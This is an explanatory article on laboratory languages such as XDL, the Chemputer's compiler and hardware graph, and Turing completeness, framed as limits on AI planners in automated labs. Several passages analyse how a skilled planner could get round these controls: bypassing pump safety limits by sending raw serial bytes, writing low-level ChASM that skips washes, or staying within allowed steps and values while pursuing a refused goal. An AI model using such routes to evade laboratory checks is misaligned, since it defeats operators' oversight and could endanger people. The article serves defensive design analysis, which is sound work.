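# Laboratory languages such as XDL as limits on what an AI planner can do

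## Function calls, laboratory languages and general code

A laboratory language is a language for describing experiments to machines. Its programs consist of steps such as add, heat and filter, each with a few settings, and software turns those steps into commands for pumps, hotplates and robot arms. The best-known example in chemistry is XDL, the Chemical Description Language, which Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow developed for the Chemputer, its modular synthesis robot. Emerald Cloud Lab, a company whose customers run experiments remotely, has its own, called Symbolic Lab Language. Both are domain-specific languages (DSLs), which are programming or description languages with a vocabulary limited to one kind of task. SQL, the language for querying databases, is a familiar example.

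Chemists and programmers wrote the first programs in these languages. Researchers now have AI language models write them too, so the languages can also limit what a model does in a laboratory. A model that can act there only by writing such a program has more freedom than one that picks from a list of fixed commands, but less than one that writes ordinary code.

### From text to a moving machine

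AI control of laboratory equipment is older than language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, dates the first case to 1990 and credits it to Jan Żytkow and colleagues. Language models made it possible to start from a goal in plain English, but they still output only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The model emits a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. The cycle repeats until the model stops making requests. AWS's *Tool use* describes the same arrangement for the models that Amazon hosts.

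The model's text reaches the hotplate only through software that may or may not be able to turn it into an action. That software fixes the action space, the set of all actions a system can request. *BioProAgent* (2026), which describes a planning system for laboratory experiments, defines its action space as the complete set of basic tools available to the agent. Some of those tools don't control hardware, such as one that drafts a protocol in English and another that looks up literature. The hardware tools cover a registry of 22 instruments.

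The planner, here usually a language model, decides which actions to request. Its skill and its action space vary independently. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a model can reason well without having any authority to act, and that an operator can give a weak model broad credentials.

### One task, three interfaces

Consider a task with no hazard in it: dissolve five grams of table salt in water, warm the solution to 40 °C and filter it. With fixed function calls, programmers write a list of operations in advance and the planner fills in the blanks. Stripped of some punctuation, its requests look like this:

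```
add(substance="sodium chloride", amount="5 g", vessel="flask")
add(substance="water", amount="50 mL", vessel="flask")
heat(vessel="flask", temperature="40 C", time="10 min")
filter(from="flask", to="bottle")
```

The planner typically sends one function call, waits for the result and then sends the next. It cannot request anything that is missing from the list of available functions. These calls usually go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. *NIMO Controller* (Yoshikawa and Tamura, 2026) uses MCP to expose every function of an automated laboratory, so that human users and AI agents work through the same set of calls.

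Software can inspect each function call immediately before it takes effect. Dos Reis and Dravid (2026), in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, built an interface for electron microscopes that does this. It has 30 functions, each with a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. The tilt of the specimen stage must be between −80° and +80°, and an exposure must last between a thousandth of a second and 60 seconds. A request for a tilt of 95° returns an error that names the invalid field, and the request never reaches the microscope. The published tests used a simulator, so the result so far is only about software. Dos Reis and Dravid call the property "bounded execution" rather than safety, because a range check is no substitute for hardware interlocks, a model of beam damage or an operator's approval.

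These checks look at one call at a time. A series of individually allowed calls can still produce an outcome that nobody would have allowed, which Zhu and Cai class as a problem of composition. A person approving "heat the flask to 40 °C" may be unable to find out what comes next, because the planner may not have chosen it yet. Leaving later steps undecided also makes the method useful. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, call the method interpreted automation and give the example of a titration in which the planner adds a little, reads the colour sensor and decides whether to add more, until the solution turns purple.

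In a laboratory language the salt task becomes a single document. In XDL, with the real syntax simplified, it would run roughly as follows:

```
Reagents: sodium chloride, water
Vessels:  flask, filter

Add     sodium chloride, 5 g, to flask
Add     water, 50 mL, to flask
Heat    flask to 40 °C for 10 min, with stirring
Filter  contents of flask
```

The planner can combine the language's steps in any order and at any length. The whole program is written before the robot moves, so a reviewer can examine the order and combination of steps as well as each step alone. A chemist can read the program, which the Glasgow editor makes easier by showing each step as an English sentence. A compiler, the software that turns the procedure into commands for a particular machine, can check whether the robot has the equipment it needs, and other software can simulate the run first. Alampara and colleagues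 give an example of the kind of error this catches, an instruction to put 1000 mL of solvent into a 100 mL flask. Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, get a similar benefit by displaying an agent's whole protocol as a diagram that people can edit.

Laboratory languages such as XDL are rigid and require a good deal of preparation. Alampara and colleagues judge that, for typical laboratory work, formalising a protocol often takes more effort than automation saves. They also describe a compromise in which the plan stays fixed during a run and the model revises it between runs, with a new check each time.

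General code is the third option, and a common one; the same review calls Python the de facto language for protocols.

```
doser.dispense("sodium chloride", grams=5)
pump.dispense("water", ml=50)
hotplate.set_temperature(40)
while not camera.is_clear("flask"):
    time.sleep(30)
pump.transfer("flask", "filter")
```

This version is arguably better chemistry, because it waits until the salt has dissolved rather than for a fixed time. But the planner can now request anything that Python and the computer's permissions allow. The same file could open a network connection, delete the log or bypass the safety limits in the pump's software. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, show that pump control at the lowest level is a short string of bytes sent down a serial cable. If a library blocks a dangerous flow rate, a script with access to the cable can send the bytes directly.

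A reviewer can read a Python script before it runs, just as with XDL, but can learn less from it about what will happen. The script's behaviour may depend on data that it fetches while running, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no method can predict the behaviour of every program. Sometimes the code runs without a pause for review. Coscientist, a system that Alampara and colleagues describe, used the language model GPT-4 to search the web for protocols, write Python as the experiment went along, run it on liquid-handling robots and debug it after errors.

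Real systems mix function calls, laboratory languages and general code. Anthropic lists a tool for running shell commands among its standard function calls, and a planner with only that tool has the action space of general code. Similarly, in the XDL package that the Cronin Group distributes, a Python script loads the XDL file and prepares it for a particular robot. A planner that supplies only the XDL file is confined to XDL, but if it also writes the script, it can use all of Python.

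Current practice leans towards mixing these approaches. Anthropic released the Model Hardware Standard, a common driver layer for laboratory and factory devices, as a preview on 27 August 2026, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026). Its basic commands include simple ones such as "read" and "write", and according to Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, an agent can issue them through MCP calls, a command line or files of code. In one test, the company's model, Claude, began with single calls, repeatedly nudging a laser and checking the beam through a camera, and then wrote a script that did the whole alignment in one command.

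### Four kinds of limit

A laboratory language can narrow the action space in four separate places, and few languages are equally strict in all of them.

The most visible limit is vocabulary. XDL had 44 top-level steps when Mehr, Craven and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution*, and a planner cannot use an operation that has no step of its own and cannot be built from the others. This limits the products it can make much less than the operations it can use, because chemists reuse a few operations in many syntheses. *Robotic Modules for the Programmable Chemputation of Molecules and Materials*, also from the Glasgow group, reports about 8,500 operations on the Chemputer that used just 22 steps, with code covering 17 different reactions.

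A language can also restrict parameter values, such as temperature, amount and duration. Some restrictions are fixed, like the microscope's tilt range. Others depend on the laboratory's current state. In the design by Yang and colleagues, a request to heat to 80 °C is accepted only if the heater is free, 80 °C is within its safe range and its calibration supports that setting.

Control flow is the order in which steps run, including loops and conditions. A program written as a plain list runs each step once, so a reader can see everything it will do by reading it through. Such a list cannot express a condition such as "heat until clear". The Glasgow group has been loosening this limit. In 2024, *Reaction blueprints and logical control flow for parallelized chiral synthesis* added reusable functions and iteration to XDL.

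The last limit is on named resources, the vessels, reagents and devices that a program may refer to. An XDL file refers to abstract vessels, and a second file, the hardware graph, lists what a particular robot has and how the parts connect. If no bottle of acid is attached, the robot cannot carry out a step that adds acid. This limit therefore depends more on what the laboratory has connected than on the language's grammar, and the same program can do different things on two robots. The limit also depends on correct labels, because without extra sensors the software has only a bottle's name and cannot check its contents.

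The salt program shows how little the four limits overlap. Replacing "sodium chloride" with the name of another solid leaves the vocabulary, temperature and control flow unchanged. Only a limit on resources could catch the change, unless someone has written a rule about that substance.

### Permitted effects and computing power

A language's computing power is the range of calculations its programs can express. This is easy to confuse with its permitted effects, which are the changes in the world that its steps can cause. A language with loops, variables and arithmetic could calculate prime numbers, but if its only physical step were "stir", its programs could affect the laboratory only by stirring. A language with no loops and a step called "run this shell command" could calculate almost nothing by itself, but it could cause any effect that the computer can.

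The distinction matters when reading claims about XDL. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* concerns a version of the system that is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation given unlimited time and memory. Turing completeness alone does not determine which reagents a program can access or how hot it can make them.

Whether a program's effects are permitted depends on the whole program, so it is hard to judge from a list of steps. Adding, heating and filtering are each ordinary steps, and much of synthetic chemistry consists of them.

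### What the languages were for

Chemists designed laboratory languages such as XDL to make procedures easier to share and automate. Published procedures are written in prose and are often incomplete, so an expert has to fill the gaps. Automation had not helped much, because each robot had its own instruction set. Before XDL, Mehr and colleagues recall, running a synthesis on the Chemputer meant translating it by hand into low-level hardware commands. This was slow and error-prone, and the translation worked on no other machine. They wanted a vocabulary close to that of the chemical literature that any suitable robot could execute, and they demonstrated it with automated syntheses of 12 known compounds, including the anaesthetic lidocaine. *Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics* (Hammer, Leonov and colleagues, 2021) presents XDL as an exchange format. One laboratory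 publishes the file, and another runs it on its own robot or by hand and should get the same result.

Protocols are hard to move between instruments. Yang and colleagues note that some centrifuges take their speed in revolutions per minute and others as a multiple of gravity. "Incubate for 24 hours" can mean 24 hours from the command or from the moment the temperature settles, which one manual advises allowing at least two hours for. Having a language model write the device code directly does not remove the difficulty. According to *LabCompiler* (2026), this tends to tie the scientific content to one set of hardware, so the code has to be generated or revised again for new instruments.

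The 2020 XDL paper treats safety as protection against mistakes. A chemist corrects the code, and the code is tested in simulation. The language's designers assumed that whoever wrote a procedure wanted it to work as described. Researchers later treated the language as a way to restrain whoever writes the code. Yang and colleagues state that their checks should also guard against "misaligned, erroneous, or malicious scientists", in a system where the scientists include AI agents.

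The older purpose of these languages, writing procedures that any robot can run, is partly compatible with the newer one of limiting an AI planner. A program that is clear enough for any robot to run is also clear enough to inspect. But the two purposes conflict over vocabulary. Mehr and colleagues set out to build a language able to "express the synthesis of virtually any molecule", and the closer a language comes to that aim, the less its vocabulary rules out.

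How much this matters depends on the planner's skill at reaching its goal. An unskilled planner overfills flasks, invents steps and leaves vessels unnamed, and all four kinds of limit can stop some of those errors. A skilled planner makes few of them. If the laboratory would refuse its goal, a skilled planner will look for a program that uses only existing steps, keeps every value in range and calls only for bottles that are on the shelf. The question is which limits in XDL and similar languages would still stop it.

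## How an XDL file becomes machine commands

Software reads an XDL file, fits it to a particular robot and then runs it. In the Cronin Group's Python package, each of these three stages takes about one line of code. A request can fail at any stage, but little is lost if it fails during reading or fitting, because no liquid has moved yet.

### Hardware, reagents and procedure

XDL borrows its format from XML, a general way of marking up text with named tags in angle brackets. A basic file has a hardware part, which lists the vessels that the procedure needs, a reagents part, which lists the chemicals, and a procedure part, which lists the steps in order. The salt task looks roughly like this in XDL's own markup:

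```
<Synthesis>
  <Hardware>                        <!-- vessels, by role -->
    <Component id="flask"  type="reactor" />
    <Component id="funnel" type="filter" />
    <Component id="bottle" type="flask" />
  </Hardware>
  <Reagents>                        <!-- chemicals, by name -->
    <Reagent name="sodium chloride" />
    <Reagent name="water" />
  </Reagents>
  <Procedure>                       <!-- steps, in order -->
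    <Add vessel="flask" reagent="sodium chloride" mass="5 g" />
    <Add vessel="flask" reagent="water" volume="50 mL" />
    <HeatChill vessel="flask" temp="40 °C" time="10 min" stir="true" />
    <Transfer from_vessel="flask" to_vessel="funnel" volume="all" />
    <Filter vessel="funnel" filtrate_vessel="bottle" />
  </Procedure>
</Synthesis>
```

Whoever writes the file invents the names "flask", "funnel" and "bottle" for the abstract vessels. The file doesn't identify the pump or tube that will serve them. The Add step requires a vessel, a reagent and an amount. HeatChill, which covers both heating and cooling, takes a target temperature and a time. The filter step includes a destination for the liquid because the salt water is the product in this task.

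Even a program this short may need a person to carry out one of its steps. On the early Chemputer that Steiner (2018) describes in his Glasgow doctoral thesis, *From Code to Molecule*, a chemist put solid starting material into the reactor by hand, so the chemist would have to do the first Add step.

XDL has a few kinds of steps. Add, Transfer and Separate move material between vessels. Steps for heating, stirring and waiting control conditions inside a vessel, as does EvacuateAndRefill, which replaces the air with an inert gas. Filter, Evaporate, Dry and Recrystallize help isolate a product. A few steps, such as Repeat, control other steps.

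The parameters force chemists to write down details that prose recipes often omit. *Digitization and validation of a chemical synthesis literature database in the ChemPU* (Rohrbach, Šiaučiulis and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples: how many times to pump out the air and refill the flask, and how fast to add a reagent when the speed matters.

### The hardware graph

The hardware graph describes the robot as a network whose nodes are modules such as pumps, valves, flasks and filters. The edges are the routes between them, usually tubes, although Hammer and colleagues also count the path of a robot arm as an edge.

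Steiner drew his graphs in a free diagram editor. He used a picture for each module and gave each line the colour of the label on the real tube, so that a user could quickly compare the drawing with the machine. The graphs also contain the data that the software needs, including each pump's network address, each flask's capacity and current volume, and the make of any stirrer or heater attached. Each line from a valve also records the port that the tube plugs into.

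The plumbing includes a row of syringe pumps, each with a rotary valve, which the Glasgow group calls the backbone. A typical backbone has six pumps and six valves. According to Rohrbach and colleagues, each valve connects to its pump, its neighbours and a waste container, which leaves room for three or four reagents, solvents or modules. A machine with six valves has about 18 to 24 free connections. A separator or a filter uses two of them, so only a small number of different chemicals are available in one run.

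To fit a procedure to this network, the compiler first works out which modules, connections, reagents and temperatures it requires, then compares those requirements with the graph. In an example from Mehr and colleagues, a step at 87 °C needs a reactor on a heater whose range includes that temperature. When they made lidocaine, the software chose a filter with a heating jacket as the reactor. The same vessel was later used to precipitate, filter and dry the product.

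The compiler can also adapt a template of the robot into a graph for one procedure. A chemist then connects the bottles in the positions shown, and Mehr and colleagues leave the chemist responsible for making sure the bottles match the graph. Because the bottles are connected to suit the program, an unusual chemical in the reagents list will not stop the program if the person at the bench routinely connects whatever the graph shows.

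### From one step to many commands

After matching the vessels, the compiler expands each step into a tree of smaller ones. For example, Recrystallize breaks down into heating, stirring and cooling. The compiler also passes each parameter to the right branch, so a recrystallisation time applies to the cooling period, after the solid has dissolved. The expansion continues until every branch ends in an operation the hardware can perform directly. In the procedures that Rohrbach and colleagues ran, an average of 20 XDL steps became 266 machine operations.

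Some of those operations have no corresponding step in the XDL file. All liquids on the Chemputer share the backbone, so the compiler adds washes to keep residue from one liquid from contaminating the next. The order of the steps and a set of chemical compatibility rules determine when it adds a wash and which solvent it uses. A chemist who reviews only the XDL file will not see these washes, although they use solvent and produce waste.

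ChASM, short for chemical assembly language, is a more basic instruction language than XDL. It is named after the assembly languages of ordinary computing, which are one level above the raw codes a processor executes. Alampara and colleagues describe the Chempiler as translating XDL into ChASM, while the 2021 and 2022 Glasgow papers use the name XDLEXE for the compiled, robot-specific file. Steiner's thesis covers ChASM in detail because it was written two years before the XDL paper, when chemists wrote ChASM by hand.

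Steiner's worked example shows how much detail that took. The published recipe that he was translating contains the sentence "The layers were separated", about a mixture of water and ether that settles into two layers. In ChASM it became eight commands, given here with shortened names:

```
SET_STIR_RPM(separator, fast)
START_STIR(separator)
WAIT(60)
SET_STIR_RPM(separator, slow)
WAIT(settling_time)
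STOP_STIR(separator)
MOVE(separator_bottom, waste, 100)
SEPARATE(waste, separator_top)
```

The machine stirs the mixture hard for a minute, as a chemist would shake a separating funnel, and then slowly, which helps droplets to come off the walls and foam to collapse. The MOVE command sends 100 mL of the lower layer to waste, a rough estimate of most of it. This leaves less for the final command, SEPARATE, which is slow. SEPARATE sends the rest of the lower layer to waste and leaves the upper layer in the separator. A sensor measures electrical conductivity, which is much higher in the watery layer than in the organic one, so a change in the reading marks the boundary.

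Steiner also added steps that were not in the recipe. He stirred faster while stopping the reaction, waited for a slow-dissolving salt to dissolve, and rinsed the flask three times to avoid leaving product behind. Experienced chemists do these things without being told, but for a robot to do them, someone has to write them into the program or the compiler.

The Chempiler expands each MOVE command into valve and pump operations by searching the graph for the shortest path between the two vessels. If both are on the same valve, the valve turns to the source, the pump draws liquid in, the valve turns to the destination and the pump pushes the liquid out. If they are further apart, the pumps pass the liquid along the backbone, each drawing in what its neighbour pushes out. For volumes larger than one syringe, the first pump refills while the others pass on the previous load. In one of Steiner's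 examples, this moved two syringefuls in six cycles instead of eight.

At the lowest level, a command travels over a network to a small circuit board on the pump or valve. The board acknowledges the command, turns the motor and reports when it has finished. Each valve port is marked by a magnet. A sensor detects the magnet, and the motor stops at the centre of the magnetic field. During Steiner's synthesis of the antihistamine diphenhydramine, each pump made between 500 and 1,800 moves. A simulated run of the same synthesis produced 22,545 lines of log.

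ChASM commands do not depend on the make of the equipment. The command that sets a stirring speed works on both a hotplate stirrer and an overhead stirrer, and another layer of software converts it into the text strings each manufacturer's device accepts. Before he had the Chempiler, Steiner controlled the diphenhydramine synthesis with a single Python script of more than 2,000 lines, which mixed the chemistry with the details of the plumbing. Moving those details into the graph allowed the same chemical instructions to run on a different machine.

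A planner that writes ChASM directly can still use only the devices in the graph, but it controls details that the XDL compiler would otherwise handle and could leave out the washes between reagents. Hammer and colleagues present access to the lower layers as an advantage, because developers need it for debugging. An operator who wants XDL to act as a limit has to keep the planner away from those layers and from the compiled file, which contains the operations the robot will carry out.

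### When a module is missing

XDL is the abstract language, and the ChemPU is the system that connects it to particular hardware. A chemist can therefore write a valid XDL file that the available robot cannot run. According to *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, almost any chemical platform can run a procedure made up of additions, heating and stirring. A procedure that includes evaporation or column chromatography, a method of purification, needs a machine with those modules.

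The compiler compares the file with the graph and reports any modules that are missing or do not meet the requirements. The user can then change either the hardware or the procedure. Mehr and colleagues tested this on a second Glasgow robot with a completely different set of low-level instructions. The robot had no modules for heating or filtering, so it could run only some of the Chemputer's procedures, and the software flagged the actions the robot could not perform. It was able to run a published synthesis of a large metal-oxide cluster.

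A robot's hardware can rule out a lot of chemistry that the language allows, but this limit applies only to that robot. Mehr and colleagues analysed the equipment needs of 523 published procedures and estimated that the six most basic modules would be enough for about 60% of them. Adding a module for very low temperatures would cover roughly another 30%.

### Syntheses on real machines

The first major demonstration was of the graph and the Chempiler, before XDL itself. *Organic synthesis in a modular robotic system driven by a chemical programming language* (2019), which appeared online in November 2018, reported automated syntheses of three drugs. Chemistry World gave these figures:

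| Drug | Use | Chemical steps | Yield | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diphenhydramine hydrochloride | Antihistamine and sleep aid | 4 | 58% | 77 hours |
| Rufinamide | Anticonvulsant | 3 | 46% | 38 hours |
| Sildenafil | Erectile dysfunction | 4 | 44% | 102 hours |

Yield is the amount of product obtained as a share of the theoretical maximum. For rufinamide, the comparable yield by hand was 38%. Steiner also ran the same ChASM file for rufinamide on two physically different platforms and got comparable yields and purities, which was the best early evidence that code could move between machines. Both platforms were Chemputers, with the same kinds of pumps and valves in different arrangements.

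The 2020 system added XDL and a program called SynthReader, which translated published procedures into it. SynthReader worked mostly by fixed rules, because Mehr and colleagues knew of no large set of labelled procedures for training a model. It used 16,582 text patterns to label reagents, amounts and temperatures, then picked out the actions and converted them into XDL steps. One pattern, for example, matches phrases of the form "a solution of X in Y". A simple statistical classifier helped it recognise chemical names from fragments of two to four letters. SynthReader also filled in some details that chemists leave unstated, such as a solvent's boiling point.

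SynthReader processed 523 of 559 procedures (94%) from the journal *Organic Syntheses* without a fatal error, but a completed translation can still be wrong. Mehr and colleagues warned against trusting the output blindly and left a chemist to correct it in the editor. The lidocaine text went into SynthReader unmodified, and the Chemputer made the drug in 53% yield. A five-step synthesis of a fluorinating agent gave a 23% overall yield, an average of about 75% per step. These runs show that the system can turn published text into a product for selected procedures when a chemist checks the code.

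In 2022 the group tried a much wider range of reactions, chosen to represent the main types in organic chemistry. Rohrbach and colleagues translated 103 procedures into XDL and ran 53 of them on seven ChemPU systems, for a total of more than 1,000 hours. Their database marks each procedure as translated or, if it has worked on a machine, validated. About half of the procedures had only been translated.

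The machines' yields were generally close to the published ones, but often only after the chemists had revised the procedure. They had to fill gaps in the original text or change steps that suited a person better than a robot, such as steps where an unexpected solid blocked a tube. To test reliability, they ran one finished procedure 12 times. Ten runs succeeded, with an average yield of 94% and a minimum of 89%. In the other two, the machine misidentified the boundary between two liquid layers.

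Rauschen, Guy, Hein and Cronin (2024) tested portability more directly in *Universal chemical programming language for robotic synthesis repeatability*. They ran XDL procedures, each about 50 lines of code per reaction, on four hardware systems in two laboratories. These runs are stronger evidence of portability than runs on rearranged Chemputers, because each kind of robot needs its own software to connect XDL steps to its hardware.

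Most of this evidence comes from the group that designed the language, and Cronin founded a company, Chemify, to commercialise the technology. Still, the experiments made real compounds with measured yields and purities, and the 2022 paper reports its failed runs. The results support the claim that XDL can drive a robot through a wide range of known reactions, but they give less reason to expect a newly written file to work the first time.

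### Where a request fails

The salt program can go wrong at each of the three stages, and some changes cause no failure at all.

| Change to the program or the bench | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A step called Levitate | Reading | The parser finds no such step |
| A missing angle bracket | Reading | The file is not valid XML |
| Heating to 400 °C on a heater that reaches 300 °C | Fitting | The compiler reports an unsuitable module |
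| Filtering on a robot with no filter | Fitting | The compiler reports a missing module |
| Undissolved salt blocks a tube | Running | The transfer fails |
| The bottle marked "water" holds something else | None | The run finishes with the wrong contents |

Parsing catches errors of form and vocabulary, while compilation catches mismatches between the program and the graph, including some in the routes liquids must take. In Steiner's version, for example, the Chempiler raised an error if two vessels had no pump and valve between them. A simulated run can reveal more problems before the real one, but it also relies on an accurate graph.

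Problems with the physical materials appear only when the machine runs, and the software has limited information about them. Steiner's Chempiler tracked the volume in each vessel by adding and subtracting what it had moved. It did not measure the level, so a leak would make the total wrong without causing an error. The software issued a warning if the total exceeded a vessel's capacity. Later modules have more sensors. The chromatography unit that Rohrbach and colleagues added monitors pressure, solvent vapour and the level in the waste drum, and pauses the separation if any of them passes a set threshold.

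The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to catch. In Steiner's graphs, every vessel had a data field for the chemical inside it, but he reserved the field for future use. The software located each reagent by the name of its flask. The later compiler compares the reagents in a procedure with those in the graph, but again by name. The requirements that Mehr and colleagues describe do not cover what the finished product is or whether anyone should make it.

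## Loops, conditions and Turing completeness in XDL

The salt program runs from top to bottom and performs each step once. But chemists often repeat a procedure with new starting materials, or look at the flask before deciding what to do next. Between 2024 and 2026, the Glasgow group added ways to write both kinds of instruction in XDL. With these additions, XDL can carry out any computation on a suitable robot.

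### Blueprints, Repeat blocks and queues

XDL gained repetition first, through blueprints. A blueprint, introduced in *Reaction blueprints and logical control flow for parallelized chiral synthesis in the Chemputer* (Šiaučiulis, Knittl-Frank and colleagues, 2024), is a procedure with blanks for the reagents and settings, equivalent to a function in ordinary programming. It can give amounts relative to one another, such as two parts of one reagent to one of another, and the software works out the grams and millilitres from each reagent's molecular weight and density.

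In simplified form, a blueprint based on the salt task might look like this:

```
Blueprint Dissolve (solid, vessel, time = 10 min)
    Add        solid, 5 g, to vessel
    Add        water, 50 mL, to vessel
    HeatChill  vessel to 40 °C for time, with stirring

Repeat for each reagent with the role "salt", each in its own flask
    Dissolve (solid = the reagent, vessel = the flask)
```

The Repeat block selects the salts by pattern matching rather than by name. The software goes through the reagents list and picks out every entry with the right role. A block can also match reagents by physical state or vessels by type, and nesting one block inside another can produce every combination of two sets of inputs.

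The group tested these features on a family of catalysts that favour one of two mirror-image forms of a product. Each catalyst takes three reactions in a row to make, and the procedures differ mainly in the starting material. The Chemputer made three of the catalysts unattended, in 34 to 38 hours each, with overall yields of 58%, 77% and 46%. A chemist who made the second catalyst by hand, as a mixture of both mirror-image forms, got 83%.

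One blueprint did not work unchanged for all three catalysts. The acid used in the second reaction for the first catalyst caused side products or decomposition with the other two. The chemists could switch to hydrogen chloride by changing a single input, but they later wrote a separate blueprint because a different clean-up procedure worked better.

The robot then used the catalysts to make 12 products, with yields of 42% to 97%. Making the catalysts and the products took 13 automated runs, one of which lasted 54 hours.

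Chemists can reuse the third catalyst, but it breaks down if it sits too long in the mildly acidic reaction mixture. To save time, the group divided the procedure into parallel queues, so that the robot could purify the product of one cycle while the next reaction was running. The file lists what must finish before each operation can start, and the software works out the order. When the group ran the same steps one after another, the catalyst lost its activity faster. With queues, a single dose produced four batches of one product. In another run, a nested Repeat block used one dose to make four different products from two aldehydes and two nitrostyrenes. Each run took nearly 28 hours.

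All of these loops run over a list that is complete before the robot starts, so the software can write out every pass as a longer version of the salt program. The interpreter did this in the four-product run, turning the nested block into a list of experiments. Nothing in the program depended on what happened in the flask. On the first attempt at the four batches, the reaction went too fast in the early cycles and too slowly in the later ones. The chemists noticed this themselves and set a shorter time for the first cycle and a longer one for the fourth.

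The compact file is harder to review by eye, though. One new entry in the reagents list can add a whole experiment to a Repeat block further down, and a file with queues does not give a single order of steps, so a reviewer also needs the expanded list of steps.

### Reacting to sensors

By 2024, XDL could respond to sensors in a few set ways. *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine* (Leonov, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) added dynamic steps, which check a sensor as they run. One adds a reagent slowly and pauses whenever the mixture gets too warm. The group used it to add hydrogen peroxide to a 25-gram reaction that gives off a lot of heat, and the mixture stayed below the published limit of 75 °C during the addition.

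Another dynamic step, DoUntil, repeats an action until a reading meets a target. Canty and Abolhasani (2024), in *Reproducibility in automated chemistry laboratories using computer science abstractions*, give the example of adding acid one millilitre at a time until the mixture reaches a chosen pH. They note that XDL's loops can also stop after a set number of attempts.

A dynamic step makes its decisions in Python code, which reads the current state and returns a list of steps to run next. Someone writing an XDL file could fill in the step's settings but could not write a new choice between two actions. In the supplement to their 2025 preprint of *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, Gahler, Thomas, Lach and Cronin give an example that XDL could not express in 2024: add reagent A only if the mixture is red after the reaction.

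For that reason they write that XDL was not yet a programming language, and they compare it to HTML, the markup language for web pages. They use a strict definition that requires a programming language to be Turing complete. Šiaučiulis and colleagues, in the same research group, had called XDL a programming language in their 2024 paper. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, though XDL did lack the feature.

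### Measure and condition

The published version of the paper, from January 2026, describes two additions that supply it. A Measure step compares a sensor reading with a given value and stores the answer, true or false, under a name. Any other step can then have a condition attribute that refers to that name, and the robot skips the step if the condition is false. In the salt task this could look as follows:

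```
<Measure step_id="cloudy" target="flask" quantity="colour"
         comparison_value="white" true_if="equal" />
<HeatChill vessel="flask" temp="40 °C" time="10 min"
           stir="true" condition="cloudy" />
<Transfer from_vessel="flask" to_vessel="funnel" volume="all" />
```

If undissolved salt makes the mixture look white, the robot heats it for ten minutes before moving it to the filter. If the mixture is clear, the robot moves it straight away. A step with the condition "not cloudy" would run only when the mixture is clear. A condition can also combine several measurements, such as requiring a mixture to be red, below 50 °C and between pH 4 and 9.

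The stored answer stays the same until another measurement replaces it. To heat until the salt has dissolved, the programmer has to put both the measurement and the heating inside a Repeat block that ends when "cloudy" is false.

Measurements of this kind can be unreliable. When Leonov and colleagues tried to detect the end of a reaction by its colour, fixed thresholds failed because the light in the room changed, so they used the rate of colour change instead. Gahler and colleagues had the easier task of telling orange, blue and green solutions apart with a camera. They suggest chemical uses for conditions, including a watchdog routine that pauses the run if a temperature reading is out of range, restarts and retests the temperature controller, and alerts the operator if that fails. However, the runs they report were computations and did not make any compounds.

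### A Turing machine made of vials

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each of which holds a symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The machine is in one of a fixed number of states, which serve as a small memory. A table gives, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The machine stops when it enters the "halt" state. Given enough time, Turing machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A system is Turing complete if it can imitate every Turing machine.

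Gahler and colleagues argue that Turing machines and XDL can simulate each other. A Turing machine can simulate an ordinary computer, which is a textbook result, and an ordinary computer can simulate an XDL run, because the Chemputer's software has a simulation mode. A Turing machine can therefore simulate XDL, so XDL cannot compute anything that a laptop cannot. This part of the argument covers only the control program. Simulating the commands does not predict what colour a real reaction will turn, so the simulation has to take the sensor readings as given.

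To show that XDL can imitate any Turing machine, researchers wrote one as a set of nested blueprints. The outermost is a Repeat loop that runs until the machine halts or hits an error. On each pass, Measure steps read the state and the current symbol. A series of conditional steps, which encodes the machine's transition table, then selects what to do, and other steps write the symbol, move the head and update the state. A programmer can create a different Turing machine by changing only the table.

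The group also ran it on a real robot, a Chemputer with three pumps, five valves, a camera and 18 vials. Eight vials served as the tape, where an empty vial stood for 0, an orange one for 1, and blue and green ones for extra symbols. In a second row of eight, a single orange vial marked the head's position. The colours in the last two vials gave the state.

One of the programs was a three-state Busy Beaver. The Busy Beaver is a standard puzzle about the most 1s that a machine with a given number of states can write on a blank tape before it halts. For three states the answer is six, and the robot finished with six orange vials in a row. Under a typical rule, if the machine is in state A at an empty vial, it fills the vial with orange, moves right and switches to state B.

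The robot also added 5 and 3. The tape began with their binary forms, 101 and 0011, separated by a blue vial. The program took each 1 from the left-hand number and added it to the matching digit of the other number, five places to the right. Adding the last 1 in 101 to 0011 gave 0100, which is 4. Adding the first 1, which stands for 4, gave 1000, which is 8.

### What the proof covers

In the preprint's supplement, Gahler and colleagues define "XDL" as the language together with its software and a robot to run it on, so the proof does not apply to an XDL file alone. The robot is essential because the vials provide the memory. Measure steps store only true-or-false answers, under names already in the file, so without the vials a program could keep track of only a fixed number of facts.

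Any real robot has a finite number of vials, whereas a Turing machine's tape is endless. Proponents of XDL's Turing completeness reply that every program that halts uses only a finite length of tape, so in principle someone could build a robot large enough to run it. Computer scientists make the same allowance when they call a laptop Turing complete, and by that convention XDL is Turing complete too.

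A particular robot, though, has a finite number of configurations, so a computer could find out whether any table halts on it by simulating it. Eight tape vials with four possible symbols each can hold 65,536 patterns. Multiplied by eight head positions and 16 colour pairs for the state, this gives about 8.4 million configurations. If the machine takes more steps than that without halting, it must have repeated a configuration and will cycle for ever. With 16 more tape vials, the number of configurations would rise to about 10<sup>17</sup>, and simulation would no longer be practical in the worst cases.

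### What the change costs a checker

Conditions make checking harder even without loops. A plain list of steps has one possible sequence. Adding one condition makes two, and 20 independent conditions make about a million. A reviewer can't read through that many, even though the language may still be far from Turing complete.

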